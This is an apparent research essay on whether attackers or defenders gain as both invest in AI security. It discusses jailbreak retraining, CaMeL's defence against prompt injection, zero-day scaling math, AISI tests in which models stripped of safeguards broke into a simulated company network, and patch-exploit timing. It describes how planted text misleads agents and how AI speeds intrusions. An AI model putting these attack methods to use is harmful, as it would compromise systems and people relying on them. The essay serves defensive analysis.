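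Quick retraining lets the victim change while the adversary learns, whereas the Go experiments kept the victim frozen. As in Go, patching a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one, and quick retraining takes advantage of this. Attackers now do much of the work of finding attacks, which the Go researchers had to do themselves.

The benefit depends on how soon the company notices an attack. If 100 people a day use a new jailbreak, fixing it after one day instead of ten prevents 900 uses. This helps a lot against fraud or spam, where harm grows with each use, but little if a single answer could cause a disaster. Monitoring may also miss some attacks entirely, and protection against unfamiliar attacks may be as patchy as it was in Go.

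### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Against prompt injection, developers can design an AI agent so that planted text cannot change what the agent sets out to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how a system called CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, does this:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan and operates tools such as email.
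3. When the task involves untrusted text, a separate model reads it and extracts the information the plan needs. It cannot send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks these labels against a security policy and allows or denies the action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's message. Planted text cannot add a step that deletes files, because the plan already exists, but it might still make the reading model return the wrong address. In that case, a policy can use the labels to block sending the report to anyone who does not have permission to read it.

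CaMeL's design allows for a model being fooled by the untrusted text it reads, which the theorem of Wolf and colleagues suggests can happen. But the theorem assumes that the attacker's text influences the model, and in CaMeL that text never reaches the planning model. In Go, by contrast, the network that chooses each move must take the adversary's stones as input.

This protection makes some tasks difficult or impossible. If a user asks the agent to follow a setup guide, the planning model has to write its program before the agent has read the guide. If the rules were loosened to let the guide add steps, planted text could add them too. Someone also has to write the security policies, and a policy strict enough to stop every leak will block some legitimate messages.

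*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a weakness in CaMeL's implementation, which writes plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Some features of this restricted form make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. The design also controls only the agent's actions, so a deceptive document can still lead to a misleading summary. It does little against jailbreaks, because the system trusts the user's instructions even when the user wants harmful help.

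## What happens as both sides invest: theory and software security

Attackers and defenders of AI systems will probably both spend more in the coming years. Scholars of war have long studied similar contests using the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing one.

Much of the debate goes back to political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 paper *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, a country that arms itself for protection makes its neighbours feel less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma gets worse when attacking is easy relative to defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Jervis described the offence-defence balance both as how much an investment in attack achieves compared with an investment in defence and as how much a country gains by striking first.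 Most later writers kept only the comparison of investments. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this ratio can change as both sides grow. They disagree with writers who assume that if $3 million of attacking forces can just defeat $1 million of defences, then $6 million should just defeat $2 million. A wall along half a border, for example, does little good because the attacker goes round it, but a wall twice as long closes the border completely. They suggest that France might have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since the French fortifications stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of cost.

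### An example with ten software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, neither more than N, then

expected zero days = A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and (N − D) / N is the chance that the defender has missed any given one of them. The table shows the results for a program with ten flaws. Its last column gives the effort an attacker would need to expect one zero day, with the defender's effort held fixed.

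| Effort on each side | Zero days the attacker can expect | Attacker's effort needed for one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half of all the flaws, further investment helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

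Whether the cost claim and the trend claim hold can therefore depend on how much each side invests. When the defender invests 5 units, the attacker needs only 2 to expect to find a zero day, but when the defender invests 9, the attacker needs 10. Someone who measured only the first two rows would wrongly expect the trend in the attacker's favour to continue.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where attackers concentrate their troops at a weak point until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front. They give four conditions that together produce it:

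- Fully covering an opening stops nearly all attacks through it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every opening.
- Before that point, the attacker can find openings with too little cover.
- The whole attack succeeds if it gets through any opening, and fails if it gets through none.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every opening. Suppose each side fires ten missiles, and each defensive missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. On average, five attacking missiles get through. If each side fires a hundred, the average rises to fifty. To stop them all, the defender would need something like a solid wall of missiles, which would interfere with one another. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker here.

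### Objections to the calculation

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds when they relax these assumptions in reasonable ways. Related discoveries would help the defender. If both sides used the same AI tool and it always found flaws in the same order, an attacker who put in no more effort than the defender would never find a zero day.

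Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defenders' searches barely reduce the supply of flaws left for attackers. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the most sophisticated study available to them supported this, though not conclusively. They reply that their formula gives the same result when both sides invest little. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the two sides will have an average of 0.1 flaws in common. The disagreement is about whether defenders can ever find most of the flaws.

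The overlap between independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws a program has. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 10 of them are the same, the program probably has about 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000. If 90 are the same, it probably has about 111, and the teams have found nearly all of them. The estimate is less reliable when both teams use the same AI model, because both may find the flaws that are easy for the model to detect and miss the rest.

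New flaws are a more serious problem for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searches for flaws to favour defence decisively only if defenders find a large majority of them, and find them faster than developers introduce new ones.

The formula also leaves out the time between finding a flaw and fixing it on every computer. It counts only zero days, but an attacker can use a known flaw on any machine that hasn't been patched. If only 80% of machines have each patch, then when both sides have found all ten flaws in the example, the attacker has no zero days left, but the average machine still has two flaws that the attacker can use. Only faster patching can reduce that number, because there are no more flaws to find.

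### The case that AI helps attackers more

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defenders cannot use AI agents as freely as attackers can. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) describes the argument in detail.

An attacking program gets a clear signal of success, because the break-in either works or it doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal, because a quiet network might be secure or might contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

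Mistakes can also hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack may lose the attacker only time, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. An AI agent also cannot solve some of the problems that hold defenders back. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, relays two of the NCSC's examples: getting the money to replace an old server and finding a time when staff can install patches.

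The Go experiments did not have this difficulty. The result of each game was also clear immediately, the defender could lose a thousand practice games without causing harm, and nobody had to approve its moves.

Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk uses of AI in defence, such as summarising threat reports, and to judge any automated action partly by how far its effects reach and whether someone can reverse it.

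In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) drew attention to how quickly the attacking models themselves were improving. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested whether three OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike an earlier test, this network had no planted route for an attacker to find. The table combines the results with the times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

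| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models ran without their safeguards against cyber misuse. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists other limits of the test: nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, though defenders could probably detect such attacks.

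These results are strong evidence that attacks are getting cheaper, but they don't show what has happened to the cost of defence. A company could presumably run a similar search on its own network for a similar price. The NCSC's Paul Chichester says government teams are already using AI to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to uncover, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. The company would then have to fix whatever the search found, and would face the obstacles that Chismon describes.

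The models are also still limited in what they can attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level.

### More patches, but no matching rise in attacks

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reports that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

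According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), by early November the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still expected incidents to rise sharply over the following months.

The NCSC's annual report, which came out the same day, says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or run the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The report adds that this advantage depends on investment and on how well organisations adopt AI. This is compatible with Chismon's argument, which was about what defenders can safely automate now, whereas the report describes what they could achieve.

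Defenders may have found many flaws first, but we can't tell from the number of patches which half of the ten-flaw table defenders are in. A thousand fixes would remove most of the flaws in a program with 1,200, but only 1% in a program with 100,000. If continued searching turned up fewer new flaws, that would be better evidence that few remain.

Attackers may also lack access to the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps. The NCSC expects that during 2027 they will reach roughly the level of the models that solved Zero Energy. If restricted access explains the calm,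 defenders' advantage is temporary.

A third possibility is that most attackers were never limited by a shortage of new flaws. The NCSC's annual report says that even hackers linked to foreign governments often use flaws that already have a patch. An attacker who can already get into unpatched systems gains less from a tool that finds new flaws.

Some attackers have begun to use AI. Expert Insights reports that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in under ten hours. Unit 42, which investigated the attack, estimates that it would once have taken at least ten days. Unit 42 belongs to a firm that sells security products, and one incident doesn't show that the overall balance has shifted.

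Fast automated attacks also predate today's AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that the WannaCry ransomware spread without human direction to between 3 million and 16 million computers because they all had the same flaw. AI could make a bigger difference by letting an attacker find a different way into each network.

### The race between patch and exploit

Defenders can find a flaw first and still have to rush. In a hypothetical case, researchers use an AI model to find a critical flaw in a program that runs on a million servers. They tell the developers privately, but news of the flaw leaks before a fix is ready.

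A leak like this helps attackers even if it gives few details, because they then know which program is worth searching. A patch helps them further, since they can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Once the patch is out, defenders race to install it before attackers can write a working exploit.

Suppose 60% of servers install a patch on the first day, and half of the remaining servers install it on each later day. An exploit ready after one day can reach 40% of servers, while one that takes five days can reach only 2.5%. AI could help attackers a great deal by saving them those four days, even if it never found a zero-day vulnerability.

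KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC asked organisations in its December post to patch internet-connected systems within hours rather than days. If 95% of the servers in the example were patched on the first day, even the one-day exploit could reach only 5% of them. But faster patching leaves less time to check that the patch won't break anything, the risk Chismon describes.

### Patching software and retraining a model

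Engineers can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 64 characters but never checks the length. A longer name spills into nearby memory, and an attacker can use this to take control. An engineer fixes the flaw by adding a check that rejects any name over 64 characters, whatever it contains. The fix lasts unless someone removes the check.

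For small programs, engineers can sometimes prove that no input will cause a certain kind of failure. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, by proving that its code matched a precise description of what it should do. Such a proof covers only what the description includes, and it takes too much work for most large programs.

A language model's tendency to obey planted instructions comes from the same billions of numbers that produce its useful behaviour, so there is no single line of code to fix. Retraining changes many of these numbers slightly, which makes the model less likely to obey instructions like the ones in its training examples. Nobody can read the new numbers and confirm that a reworded instruction will fail too. Similarly, Go programs that had learned to defend one kind of ring of stones kept losing when opponents used other kinds.

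Retraining can also weaken protection that already worked, as happened in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Software patches sometimes break things too, but engineers can keep a test for each old flaw and get a definite result each time they run it. A language model that passes a test may fail it when the wording changes slightly, or even when the wording is the same if the model's output is partly random.

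Software flaws also come in families, because programmers make the same mistake in many places. Engineers have sometimes eliminated a whole family by changing the design, as they did for SQL injection, but retraining models has not eliminated prompt injection.

Companies that run models on their own servers have a large advantage over software makers, because they can give every user a new version at once by replacing the model. A patch for widely used software has to be installed on a huge number of computers with different owners, and the resulting delay is perhaps the greatest weakness of software security. That delay nearly disappears for models on a company's own servers. It remains for models that people download, because the developer cannot make anyone replace an old copy.

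### How much of the theory applies to attacks on models

The theory's explanation of the attacker's early advantage applies well, since the attacker looks for attacks that the defender hasn't trained against. OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra fit this, because the success rate of its own trained attacker fell much further than that of outside attacks. A defender whose own attacks overlap little with other people's is probably still in the first half of the ten-flaw table.

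A turn towards defence is much less certain to follow. It requires a limited number of openings and enough resources to cover them all. The endless ways to write a jailbreak don't by themselves rule out full coverage, since a single length check blocks endlessly many overlong names. Full coverage depends on how many separate lessons a model has to learn before it can resist every jailbreak, and nobody knows that number. The Go programs learned less from each lesson than people would have.

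Fixing a weakness also protects a model less than it protects software. An attack on a patched software flaw fails every time, whereas a retrained model may still give way once in a thousand attempts, and an attacker can make a thousand attempts. A filter with a fixed failure rate is like a warship's missile defence, in that more attacks lead to more successes. If the filter misses 1% of attacks, 10,000 attacks produce 100 successes and 20,000 produce 200, even if the company doubles its spending on filters to handle the extra traffic. The company can do better than a warship because it can close an attacker's account after a few failures, and because one improvement to the filter applies to every later attack.

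Whether one opening is enough depends on what the attacker wants. One success is enough to steal a password, but not to get all the answers a novice needs to build a weapon. A defender may therefore stop the novice without covering every opening. Because the theory assumes that one opening is enough, it is too pessimistic about defence in cases like this.

New models complicate the assumption that nobody adds flaws. Each release may have weaknesses the last one lacked, so some of the defender's past work loses its value. But developers keep their old attacks and trained attackers, and can use them on the next model.

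In Howe and colleagues' measurements on small language models, the attacker gains when both sides invest more in a model of fixed size. They also found that larger models were easier to defend, an effect the ten-flaw formula does not include. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish between technology that increases what each side invests and technology that changes what a given investment achieves. A larger model is the second kind, so defence might improve with model size even if nobody covers every opening.

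The theory applies most directly to the ordinary software around a model. The program that decides which files an AI agent may open, or whether it may send an email, has specific lines of code that engineers can test, repair and sometimes prove correct. A developer who moves a decision from the model into such a program loses some flexibility but gains a defence that can improve as the ten-flaw example predicts.
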